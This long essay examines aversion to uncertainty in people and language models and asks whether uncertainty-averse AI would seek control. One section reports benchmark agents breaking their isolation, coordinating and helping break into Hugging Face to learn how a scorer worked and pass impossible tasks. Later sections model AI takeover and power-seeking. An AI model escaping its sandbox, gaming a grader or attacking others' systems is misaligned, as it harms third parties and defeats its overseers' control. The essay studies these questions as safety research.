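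This information is about probabilities, as in Attanasi and Montesano's theory of what people should pay to learn an urn's composition. But if participants know how likely each probability is, they face a two-stage lottery rather than strict ambiguity.

In two experiments published in 2016, Daniel Bennett and colleagues gave 80 participants lotteries with known odds and let them pay to find out early whether they had won. Participants gave up considerable sums, even though paying didn't change their chance of winning and they would learn the result soon anyway. Someone averse only to ambiguity would have paid nothing, because the odds were known. A model in which people dislike spending time in uncertainty explained the participants' choices well.

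Chater and Loewenstein (2015) incorporate this desire into economic theory by assuming that people directly value making sense of the world and also value seeing their lives in a positive light. These two goals can conflict when the truth is unpleasant.

### Information gaps

Russell Golman and George Loewenstein's information-gap theory explains why people seek some useless information and avoid other information that might help them. An information gap is a question that a person is aware of but can't answer with certainty. In a simplified version of their formula, such a question contributes

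$$w\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i - H(p)\Big)$$

to the person's utility. Here p_i is the probability the person gives to answer i, v_i is how good or bad it feels to believe that answer, H is the entropy of the probabilities, and w is how much attention the question gets. Attention increases with a question's importance, with how noticeable it is, and with how surprising its answer turns out to be.

For a trivia question with two equally likely answers, neither of which is good or bad news, the utility is −0.69 when w is 1. Learning the answer raises the utility to zero, so the person is curious.

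Suppose someone has a 20% chance of having an incurable disease, and v is −5 if they are ill and 0 if they are healthy. The entropy is 0.5, so not knowing has a utility of −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. If a test left their attention unchanged, knowing the result would have an expected utility of −1, so they would take the test. But if bad news doubled their attention to the disease, the expected utility would be 0.2 × 2 × (−5) = −2, and they would rather not know.

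In five experiments published in 2022, Golman, Loewenstein and two co-authors tested the theory with 2,361 people. Participants were more eager for information when the question seemed more important, even if the answer had no practical use, and when they expected the answer to be pleasant.

Unlike maxmin agents, who refuse information that would make known odds unknown, people in information-gap theory can avoid information that would remove all uncertainty.

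The theory also offers an explanation of ambiguity aversion. According to a 2021 paper by Golman, Nikolos Gurney and Loewenstein, betting on an urn makes its contents more important to a person, so they pay more attention to what they don't know about it. If paying attention to this is unpleasant, they avoid the bet. They could also feel better by thinking about something else, which requires neither learning nor control. The theory also predicts that people will bet more on uncertain events they enjoy thinking about, as a sports fan might.

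### Intolerance of uncertainty and the need for closure

In the 1990s, psychologists studying chronic worry developed a questionnaire for intolerance of uncertainty, the distress some people feel at not knowing. A widely used short version from 2007 treats wanting to know what will happen and being unable to act while uncertain as separate parts of the trait.

Intolerance of uncertainty can lead people to gather more evidence or to accept a worse option. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues reported in 1997 that people who scored high on the trait wanted more evidence before answering moderately ambiguous questions. In a 2011 experiment by Christian Luhmann and colleagues, people could gamble immediately or wait for a larger and more likely reward. High scorers chose the immediate gamble more often, apparently because they found waiting unpleasant.

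Need for closure, a concept from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, is the desire for a firm answer to a question, even a poor one, instead of continued uncertainty. Kruglanski and Donna Webster write that people "seize" on early evidence to reach an answer quickly, then "freeze" on that answer and ignore later evidence. In experiments, people under time pressure relied more on the information they saw first.

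The discomfort of being undecided can end a search early. For example, an urn is equally likely to be 20% or 80% red, and a person wins 10 for naming the more common colour. They can first draw balls, with replacement, at a cost of 0.5 each. The best plan is to draw until one colour has come up two more times than the other, which takes about three draws on average and gives the right answer 94% of the time. If each draw also brings discomfort equivalent to losing 0.3, it is best to stop after one ball. The person is then right 80% of the time and earns 0.44 less on average after paying for draws.

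Someone who minds being wrong more than being undecided would do the opposite. If mistakes mattered a little over twice as much, it would be worth drawing until one colour was three ahead, which gives the right answer 98% of the time. A dislike of uncertainty can therefore shorten or lengthen a search, depending on whether the person mainly dislikes uncertainty before the decision or after it. Ambiguity-averse agents in stopping problems can also search for too long or not at all, but they do so because they don't trust the evidence.

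### Which uncertainty do people dislike?

None of these studies fully separates ambiguity from other things people might dislike. People who get random feedback on a puzzle can't work out the rules, but they also hear repeatedly that they have failed. People who recall a time when they lacked control may also think of being poor, ill or under someone else's orders. Whitson and Galinsky kept the level of threat similar in one experiment, but they didn't measure loss of status, and no participant in that experiment learned the odds of any outcome.

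Even researchers who mention ambiguity often use the word in a different sense from Ellsberg's. Gibbs and colleagues describe work by Anyi Ma and Kay in which people who felt less in control had more negative views of ambiguous situations, such as receiving several tasks from a supervisor without being told which to do first. People who do not mind betting on Ellsberg's urn B would still find such unclear instructions unpleasant.

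The economic experiments are more precise, but they mostly measure something other than ambiguity aversion. Bartling and colleagues found that people value control when the odds are known, and Bennett and colleagues found the same for early information, so a dislike of unknown odds isn't needed to explain either result.

Ellsberg's urns could provide a cleaner test. Participants holding a bet on urn B, whose odds are unknown, could pay to have a machine refill it with 50 balls of each colour, or pay to refill it that way themselves. The amount they would pay for the machine to do it would measure how much they dislike the unknown odds, and any extra they would pay to do it themselves would measure how much they value control. If ambiguity makes people want control for its own sake, this extra amount should be larger than for a comparable change to an urn whose odds they already know.

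### From people to artificial agents

These findings would carry over to an artificial agent only if unknown odds, or lack of control, lowered the value it assigned to its situation. A maxmin objective lowers that value when the odds are unknown, and surprise minimization lowers it when the environment is unpredictable. But neither objective by itself produces the kind of compensation Kay and colleagues describe. For example, a maxmin agent with a bet on urn B gains nothing from learning about an unrelated urn, and believing in a benevolent government doesn't make its bet worth more.

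To compensate, an agent would need a general measure of how orderly the world seems, one that unrelated sources of order could raise. The measure would also have to depend on the agent's beliefs, so that seeing a false pattern could raise it. An agent rewarded only for actual results would have no reason to deceive itself in this way.

An agent could acquire a control premium if its training rewarded it for making decisions itself, in addition to rewarding the results. Researchers could look for this premium by adapting Bartling and colleagues' method. They would offer the agent a choice between acting and delegating at stated odds, then compare its choices with how it values plain lotteries with the same odds.

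Agents trained on human behaviour might also imitate these habits without having anything like human discomfort. But not all of these habits lead to taking control. According to compensatory control theory, people who have lost control often accept control by someone else, and an agent that copied them might become more willing to defer to an authority that made its surroundings predictable.

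## How language models respond to unknown probabilities and missing information

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many discussions of Ellsberg's urns and how people usually bet on them. When researchers test models on the puzzle, the models nearly always choose the urn with known odds. But when they have to act on incomplete information, they often guess instead of asking, which is hard to reconcile with a strong dislike of unknown odds.

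### Choices between urns

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. In the Ellsberg question, the models chose between two urns for a bet on red, then chose again for a bet on black. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B chose the urn with the known mix of colours for both bets in all 100 runs, which is the usual human answer. This was the only question on which all four gave the human answer every time.

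Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly, so poor reasoning about evidence doesn't seem to be the cause. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of answers that fit expected utility by only about four percentage points across the six preference questions.

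These models are now old, and 100 identical answers to a famous puzzle are closer to one observation than to 100. The models may have repeated the answer they had seen most often.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested newer but small open models: two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unstated mix. Drawing red won a prize, such as 30 dollars. The researchers varied the prize and wording and shuffled the order of the options. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people do. One version of Olmo 3 chose mostly by the order of the options, which made it look neutral. The larger Qwen3 model behaved erratically.

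Risk aversion can't explain the smaller Qwen3 model's choices. When the odds were known and the model could reason in writing before answering, it almost always chose whichever was worth more on average, the gamble or the sure payment.

But every bet was on red, so a model that expected the unknown urn to hold fewer red balls than black would also choose the known one. Both urns also paid the same 30 dollars, so a model that considered the two bets equally good could still choose the known urn every time, and a rate near 100% needn't mean a strong preference. If the unknown urn paid 33 dollars, an ambiguity-neutral model that expected an even mix would switch to it.

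The preference was also easy to shift, though not in a consistent direction. Telling the smaller Qwen3 model in a prompt that it was sad made it choose the known urn slightly more often, but adding a pattern associated with sadness to its internal activity made it choose that urn less often.

Models' attitudes to risk vary too. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that those trained to reason before answering came close to maximizing their expected payoff, while conversational models were more affected by the order and framing of the options. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports risk aversion in every model it tested. That study used the models' own estimates of their chances of success, so some of the apparent risk aversion could be ambiguity aversion. For example, if a model estimates a 60% chance of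 completing a job that pays 1 if it succeeds and costs 1 if it fails, the job is worth 0.2 on average. A model that declines the job may be risk-averse, or it may be treating its chance as anywhere from 45% to 75% and planning for the worst case, an average loss of 0.1.

### Does the preference survive rewording?

If a model were only recalling the urn puzzle, its choices should change when the same problem is worded differently. *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* ran 18 tests of bias on ChatGPT, both in their standard wording and as business decisions. For example, a question about bus stops became one about choosing suppliers. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, ChatGPT's biases included ambiguity aversion and were fairly stable across business situations. This is some evidence against pure recall, but it comes from older models, and the stability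 was reported for the biases as a group.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) replaced numerical odds with words such as "likely", which people take to mean about 80%, and "possible", which they take to mean about 60%. The models' choices became unstable. The study first used lotteries to estimate how a model interpreted each phrase, but this method can't separate the model's interpretation from its response to vagueness. A model that treats "likely" as equivalent to a 65% chance may interpret the word that way, or it may interpret it as 80% and discount it for being vague.

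*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) used four scenarios, two with an exact one in three chance of success and two with a range of 10% to 50%. The range's midpoint is 30%, slightly below one in three, so even an ambiguity-neutral model would have a small reason to prefer the exact chance. The study used paraphrases to test how sensitive the models were to wording, but the researchers could not tell whether any model had seen the scenarios in training.

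### Exploration in bandit problems

Researchers usually test exploration with several arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. They measure regret, the reward a player loses on average by not always choosing the best arm. If the best arm gives a reward 70% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, choosing the worse arm 100 times adds 20 to regret.

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared models with two standard algorithms. One adds a bonus to arms it has tried less often. The other, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible payoff for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw. When the prompt stated only a broad goal and didn't mention exploring, the models often settled early on a worse arm. *DORA Explorer* (2026) offers a way to make models explore more without retraining them. It uses a setting that gradually shifts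 from trying new arms to using the best one found.

A model that always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far can settle early, whatever its attitude to unknown odds. If it tries two arms once each and only the first gives a reward, it will stay with the first. Settling early looks like ambiguity aversion, and people also experiment too little, but all the arms in these tests start out equally unknown, so the model has no familiar option to retreat to.

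A test of ambiguity aversion would need one arm with stated odds. The model's choice on the last play would be the most informative, because nothing the model learned from that play would be useful later. If the model still avoided an unknown arm that looked just as good on average, the reason could not be a failure to see the benefits of exploring.

### Asking before acting

People's requests to AI systems often leave out important information. AI researchers call these requests ambiguous, meaning that they are unclear or incomplete, not that they involve unknown probabilities.

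*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognize an unclear question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. The study attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers but not expressions of doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews similar results. In one test, ten models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to make up missing details that they needed to use a software tool.

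Recent models have the same problem. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tested four frontier models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. When the models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. When some facts were missing but the models could ask for them, 58% to 98% were unworkable.

The models did not ask very selectively either. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. After an incorrect plan, real users left out the correcting fact 43% of the time, compared with 7% for a simulated user.

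*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) explains that models tend to ask safe, generic questions unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. Models also differ in the information they prefer to seek, and *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) uses simulations to study how these preferences affect a series of questions.

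Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give agents an explicit rule for deciding when to ask. The agent compares the expected benefit of a question with the cost of bothering the user. In the standard form of this calculation, it asks if

$$E\big[\max_a E[u(a)\mid \text{answer}]\big] - \max_a E[u(a)] > c$$

where a is an action and c is the cost of asking. The researchers tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and when questions were expensive it did up to 1.36 points of utility better.

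This rule is ambiguity-neutral. Suppose a booking agent thinks a user is 60% likely to want a morning flight and 40% likely to want an evening one. The right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Booking the morning flight without asking has an expected value of 6, so a question that reveals the user's preference is worth 4. A maxmin agent that thinks the chance of "morning" is between 40% and 80%, and can't choose at random, values the same booking at 4, so the question is worth 6 to it.

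An ambiguity-averse agent with no safe alternative should ask more questions than an ambiguity-neutral one, but current models ask fewer than even a neutral agent should. One explanation is that models are told the mix is unknown in an urn question, while users don't point out what is missing from their requests. A model that fills the gap with an assumption doesn't consider the unknown odds, so its failure to ask is weak evidence of how it would treat them.

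Some researchers don't leave it to the model to decide when to gather information. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents had to find the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver by a deadline the user hadn't stated. A separate policy determined when each agent searched a packet of six documents, did other work or asked a person, who wasn't always available. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) argues that an agent also needs accurate estimates of its own uncertainty to decide when looking for more information is worthwhile.

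*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that most tests of agents reward them for gathering information. Its own test includes situations in which looking has consequences. In one, a troupe can perform a dance only if a dragon's head was on its van and the agent sends the troupe to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that the head was on the van. The agent can look at a photograph that shows whether the head was left behind, and it can also go back in time and load the head itself. If looking makes the past unchangeable, an agent that looks at the photograph first has a 30% chance of success, while one that checks only the gate and then loads the head is certain to succeed. An agent whose training always rewarded looking might look at the photograph anyway, out of habit rather than a dislike of unknown odds.

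### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents did much more to get information in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

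METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, not stealing answers. Many of them had tasks made impossible by flaws in the benchmark, so they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached a result, but OpenAI hadn't set up this check.

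To gather information about the scorer, some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the outcome. Some of these agents had less to lose because they already expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR reports that they joined because they thought it would be broadly useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. They also couldn't question the main model involved.

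In the incident, the model clearly gave something up to seek information without permission, but this doesn't by itself show ambiguity aversion, because an ambiguity-neutral agent that wanted a high score would seek the same facts. Suppose an agent can submit its work in two ways, one that passes only under scoring rule A and one that passes only under rule B, and a pass is worth 10 points. A neutral agent that thinks the rules equally likely gets 5 points on average by guessing and 10 if it knows the rule, so it will give up as many as 5 points to find out. A maxmin agent that thinks the probability of each rule is between 0.38 and 0.62, and can't choose by tossing a coin, will give up as many as 6.2.

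If finding out costs 4, both agents will investigate. Their behaviour differs only if the cost is between 5 and 6.2. Nobody knows what probabilities OpenAI's agents gave to different scoring rules or how much they valued a pass. Ambiguity aversion might even have discouraged them from joining the attack, since its consequences were also uncertain.

### A test that separates the two motives

An experimenter can distinguish ambiguity aversion from ordinary information-seeking by holding the average payoff fixed and varying only how precisely agents know the probabilities. In the scoring problem, some agents would be told that each rule has a 50% chance of applying, and others only that each chance is between 38% and 62%. A neutral agent would pay at most 5 to learn the rule in either case. The maxmin agent would pay up to 5 if it knew the exact odds and up to 6.2 if it knew only the range.

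A simpler version removes the useful information. The agent holds a bet that pays 10 if a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls is red. It can pay to swap this bet for one with the same prize and a known 50% chance of winning. The experimenter then repeats the offer with a bet on black. The table shows the most that each of four agents would pay for each swap. A negative number means the agent would swap only if it received money.

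| Agent | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, expects an even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-averse, expects an even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral, expects 40% red | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Maxmin, with a range of 38% to 62% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If a risk-neutral agent has a single probability for red, the two prices add up to zero, because any decrease in the probability of red raises the probability of black by the same amount. A positive total is therefore a sign of ambiguity aversion. The experimenter should also offer swaps between bets with the same known odds, to check whether the model pays for any swap it is offered.

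The bet should also be part of a realistic task, so the model can't rely on memories of Ellsberg's puzzle. For example, a coding agent could have a program that runs on only one of two types of server and not know how often each type is used. The agent could use part of its computing budget to move the job to a system with a known 50% success rate. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which mostly asked models to choose between two bets, warns that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent.

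Each urn study covers part of this design. Bini and colleagues asked about both colours, and Tak and colleagues varied the wording and the prize, but neither group measured how much the models would give up to get known odds.

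## Whether uncertainty-averse AI would seek control

A language model that prefers an urn with known odds does no harm by itself. The worry is that a more capable system with the same preference would change the world until it knew the odds. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Some capable AI systems will be averse to model uncertainty, meaning that they dislike not knowing which model of the world is right.
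2. This aversion will govern the plans they make, and not only how they learn during training.
3. Reducing the uncertainty will look better to them than avoiding it.
4. Gaining control will remove more uncertainty than it creates.
5. Nothing, such as cost or a deadline, will stop them early.

If all five premises are true, such a system would keep gaining control, at people's expense if necessary. But the argument fails if any premise is false. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 17% chance that all five are true.

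### From training to plans

Engineers already build systems that fit the first premise, such as pessimistic reinforcement learning agents, though most are small. Developers train the most capable models largely to score well on average, which gives a model no reason to treat an unknown chance between 40% and 60% as worse than a known 50% chance. Language models choose an urn with known odds over one with unknown odds, but they may be repeating a famous answer. But the premise requires only that some capable systems be averse to uncertainty, and developers have a motive to build them because pessimism protects an agent from errors in its model.

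The second premise is more doubtful. If a penalty during training teaches an agent to choose a familiar option over an unfamiliar one, the agent may later choose the familiar option out of habit, without any tendency to make the other one more familiar. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) discusses the more general point that the function training rewards may differ from what the system learns to optimize internally, if it learns to optimize anything.

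Some agents, such as Cohen and Hutter's mentor-asking agent, work out a worst case every time they plan. Training can also give a language model an attitude that carries over to new situations. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples and then described itself as risk-averse. In the proposal's own early experiments, models that learned caution with small stakes were often cautious with enormous ones too. These results concern known odds, so they support the second premise only by analogy.

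### Reducing uncertainty or avoiding it

Suppose an agent earns 10 if a delivery arrives on time, and the chance of that is between 40% and 80%. By taking over the deliveries, it could make the chance a known 70%. A Bayesian agent that expects the middle of the range values the delivery at 6 and would pay up to 1 to take over. A maxmin agent, which plans for the worst case, values it at 4 and would pay up to 3. An ambiguity-averse agent has less reason to seek control if it has a good way to avoid the unknown odds, just as it has less reason to buy information.

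If the agent can also drop the task and take a sure 5, the Bayesian would still pay 1 for control, but the maxmin agent would pay only 2. If the sure payment is 6 or more, the two agents would pay the same amount. Ambiguity aversion therefore adds a reason to seek control only when the alternatives to the task are poor.

Some AIs can't avoid uncertain situations, such as one that runs a power grid and has to deal with storms and equipment failures. Such an AI might prefer control even to information, as the maxmin agent did when it could cap its chance of a loss without first learning what that chance was. Sotala's proposal that nearly any AI would benefit from a simpler environment also supports the third premise, although it doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion.

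An agent that can't avoid the uncertainty could still look for a plan that works whatever the odds are. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe this as a kind of power. If two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more of this power, because a breakdown won't ruin their trip. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish it from control over resources that people need, such as money, oxygen or other people's labour.

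Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents will want robust plans, but that such plans may not require control over people's resources. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of π could seize every chip factory, but it might do better to maintain a healthy economy that keeps producing and improving computers. They therefore stay agnostic about whether AI would seek dangerous kinds of power, and put the chance that an advanced system would do so at about 25%.

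### Empowerment

Some researchers have tried to derive power-seeking from uncertainty reduction mathematically. They measure power as empowerment, or influence over future states. If A is the agent's action and S is the state that follows, empowerment is

$$\max_{p(A)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(A)}\big[H(S) - H(S \mid A)\big]$$

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. H(S) measures how varied those actions can make the future, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain the future remains once the agent has acted.

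An agent with four doors that lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of log 4, or 1.39 nats. If each door instead leads to a random room, the agent's empowerment is zero. An agent that can only turn a lamp on or off, using a switch that does the opposite 20% of the time, has an empowerment of 0.19 nats.

An agent can gain empowerment by finding more options or by making the effects of its actions more reliable. But making the future predictable isn't enough. An agent that minimizes surprise would stay in a locked, empty cell, where its empowerment would be zero.

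*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each one by how well it fits the evidence and how probable it was beforehand, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can run it, because it would need unlimited computing power. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible future.

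Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between Self-AIXI's prediction of its own behaviour, ζ, and the best policy, π*. They then show that

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - E\Big[\sum_i R(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)\Big]$$

where R is relative entropy and the sum runs over the steps of a plan. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that is never too high. As Self-AIXI learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the estimate reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximizes empowerment, and that it would therefore seek power even without an immediate gain in reward.

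The equation follows from their definitions, and earlier work proved that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under suitable conditions. The claim about power-seeking is an interpretation, and they report no experiments that test it. Closing the gap makes the estimate accurate without giving the agent more control. Suppose Self-AIXI is in a place where its actions have no effect on what happens next, and the estimate is −0.5. Learning can raise the estimate to the true value of zero, but the agent's actions will still have no effect.

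The equation gives the agent no reason to prefer a room with four doors. Hayashi and Takahashi explain that preference by describing an agent that values empowerment for its own sake. Such an agent would seek control, but only because someone had given it that goal.

AIXI is also neutral towards ambiguity, since it averages over possible environments. If Hayashi and Takahashi were right, Bayesian agents would seek power too, but their result wouldn't show that ambiguity aversion makes power-seeking more likely.

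### Would control make the world more predictable?

People are hard to predict, which supports the fourth premise. Hallgren (2023), in *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy*, tentatively proposes that gaining power is the same as reducing the unpredictability that others cause. In Hallgren's example, Alice and Bob play chess. If Bob controls n yes-or-no variables, the game can develop in 2ⁿ ways. When n is 3, Alice faces eight possibilities. Removing one of Bob's variables would leave her with four, and reading his mind would leave her with one.

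But an agent can predict an outcome without being able to control it. If Alice reads Bob's mind and learns that he will checkmate her whatever she does, she can predict the rest of the game but can't change the result. Hallgren's measure also treats a fair coin toss as uncertainty to remove, so it fits a surprise minimizer better than an ambiguity-averse agent.

A reader of Hallgren's post objected that honest cooperation usually works better than deception when two sides deal with each other repeatedly and both can gain. Hallgren replied that, over a long enough period, an AI and humanity would compete for a fixed supply of resources. Such competition may be a reason for conflict, but it is a different reason from uncertainty.

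Taking control from people would also create new uncertainty. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow doubts that a future without people would be more predictable. Even if it were, a plan to eliminate them might depend heavily on how they responded, and so leave more to chance than the alternatives.

Ambiguity aversion can encourage or discourage a takeover, depending on whether the agent understands people or takeovers better. Suppose an AI's chance of finishing its project by cooperating is between 40% and 80%, because it doesn't know how likely people are to interfere. A takeover has a known 50% chance of success, and the AI would certainly finish if it succeeded. A Bayesian AI expects a 60% chance from cooperating, so it cooperates. A maxmin AI plans for the worst case, 40%, so it attempts the takeover.

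If the takeover's chance of success could be anything from 35% to 95%, both agents reverse their choices. The Bayesian agent expects a 65% chance and attempts the takeover, while the maxmin agent plans for 35% and cooperates. This second case seems more realistic, because AI systems learn from an enormous record of human behaviour but have no record of an AI taking over the world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter's kind would probably avoid being the first to cause such an event.

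The fourth premise is more plausible for smaller kinds of control. An AI that manages a company's computers could limit what employees can change, remove unusual software or always use the same suppliers. It would already know how to do these things and what effects they usually have. Many such steps could leave people with little control over the system, even if the AI never attempted anything as unfamiliar as a takeover.

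### The agent that never stops checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can't rule out a miscount or a false memory, so it keeps checking and building more equipment to check with. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's book, explains that for such an agent, becoming slightly more certain is always worth more than doing nothing.

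Suppose success is worth 1, the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that the number is wrong, and each check finds and corrects 90% of any remaining errors. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.009 and the second by 0.0009. In general, check number n raises it by

$$0.09 \times 0.1^{n}$$

Another check always gains something, so if checking has no downside, the AI never stops. But if each check reduces the payoff by a millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after four. The fourth check gains nine millionths of that value, while a fifth would gain only 0.9 millionths, which is less than the reduction. The remaining chance of error is one in a million.

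The AI in this example only maximizes expected utility, so endless checking doesn't require ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion can change the number of checks when checking has a downside. If a maxmin agent thinks each check finds between 50% and 90% of remaining errors, it plans for the worst case, 50%, and makes 13 checks. If it thinks the checks might find nothing, it makes none.

The fifth premise therefore depends on whether checking requires the AI to sacrifice anything it values. Bostrom's AI has no goal besides its paperclips, so it has no other use for the world's energy. An AI with several goals would have to give up progress on some of them to keep checking.

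Thorstad makes a similar point about power in general. Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful but also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe has to show that it would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, despite whatever else it values, and not just that power would help it.

Designers can also remove the incentive to keep checking by limiting both the size of the goal and the time for achieving it. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and points out that gathering resources first would delay the delivery. But after delivering the milk, this AI could still spend forever checking that it had done so. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, checking is useless once the ten minutes are up, because nothing the AI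 discovers can change whether it succeeded.

A time limit isn't enough without a limit on size, because an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight has a reason to take whatever it can before then. A repeated goal, such as making one million paperclips every year, has both limits and also gives the AI future paperclips to lose. If it seized the world's resources to recheck this year's paperclips, people might shut it down before it made next year's. A shutdown would endanger its goal much more than a miscount after thousands of checks.

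An AI with a deadline might still keep checking in case its clock was wrong and it had more time. A small penalty for each check would stop this too.

### Is power-seeking the default?

An AI might seek power whether or not it is averse to unknown odds. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, power is useful for so many goals that most capable agents will pursue it. Gallow tests this by imagining a superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about and treating those desires as random.

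With only two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four, with no outcome in common. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the agent chooses these acts with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%, respectively. An average of several random values tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so the certain act is the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst.

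The agent has no general preference for certainty, even though this looks like a dislike of uncertainty. It maximizes expected utility, and we don't know what it wants. Gallow also finds that the agent tends to preserve its current desires and to choose acts that lead to more choices, but finds no general tendency to acquire resources or stay alive. For example, if each survived round of Russian roulette led to another choice, and the safe option ended the game, the agent would probably start playing.

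*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) finds more truth in the thesis. In its simplest definition, one situation gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes available in the other, plus at least one more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the situation with more power. Free information counts as a gain in power, because the agent can always ignore it.

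Most real choices are between options that give an agent more power in some respects and less in others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the others prefers the second. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

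These proofs assume that agents maximize expected utility and know the probability of every chance event, so they don't cover ambiguity-averse agents. Such an agent may refuse free information, so it won't always pursue this form of power.

Tarsney thinks the thesis is more useful for predicting what agents will do if they have a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome they wanted. Most agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a lot to get it. It should tempt an ambiguity-averse agent even more, because having it would remove nearly all the unknown odds the agent faces. But the agent's odds of gaining that power may be the least certain odds it faces.

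Thorstad objects that earlier theorems about power-seeking assume too little about the people who design AI. In a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligence will readily drain resources from any part of the universe it doesn't care about. The model doesn't show whether designers are likely to build a system that cares so little about the places where people live. The argument from ambiguity aversion partly avoids this objection, because it starts from a feature that designers sometimes choose. But none of these authors shows that an ambiguity-averse AI would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe.

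### Could caution make AI safer?

*Risk-Averse AIs* presents the opposite hope, that caution would make AI less likely to seize control. It recommends training AI systems to treat each additional dollar as worth less than the one before, with a utility function such as

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Suppose an AI has goals its developers didn't intend. It thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that if it cooperates there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promised. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, even if a successful rebellion would win it the universe, because $394 already gives it 98% of the highest possible utility. With future payments discounted at 10% a year, this is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI in the same position would want 98% of whatever the rebellion could win.

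If p is the probability of payment and s is the probability that a rebellion succeeds, the smallest sufficient payment in dollars is

$$x = 100 \ln \frac{p}{p-s}$$

No payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is at least as likely to succeed as people are to pay. So the method can't restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win.

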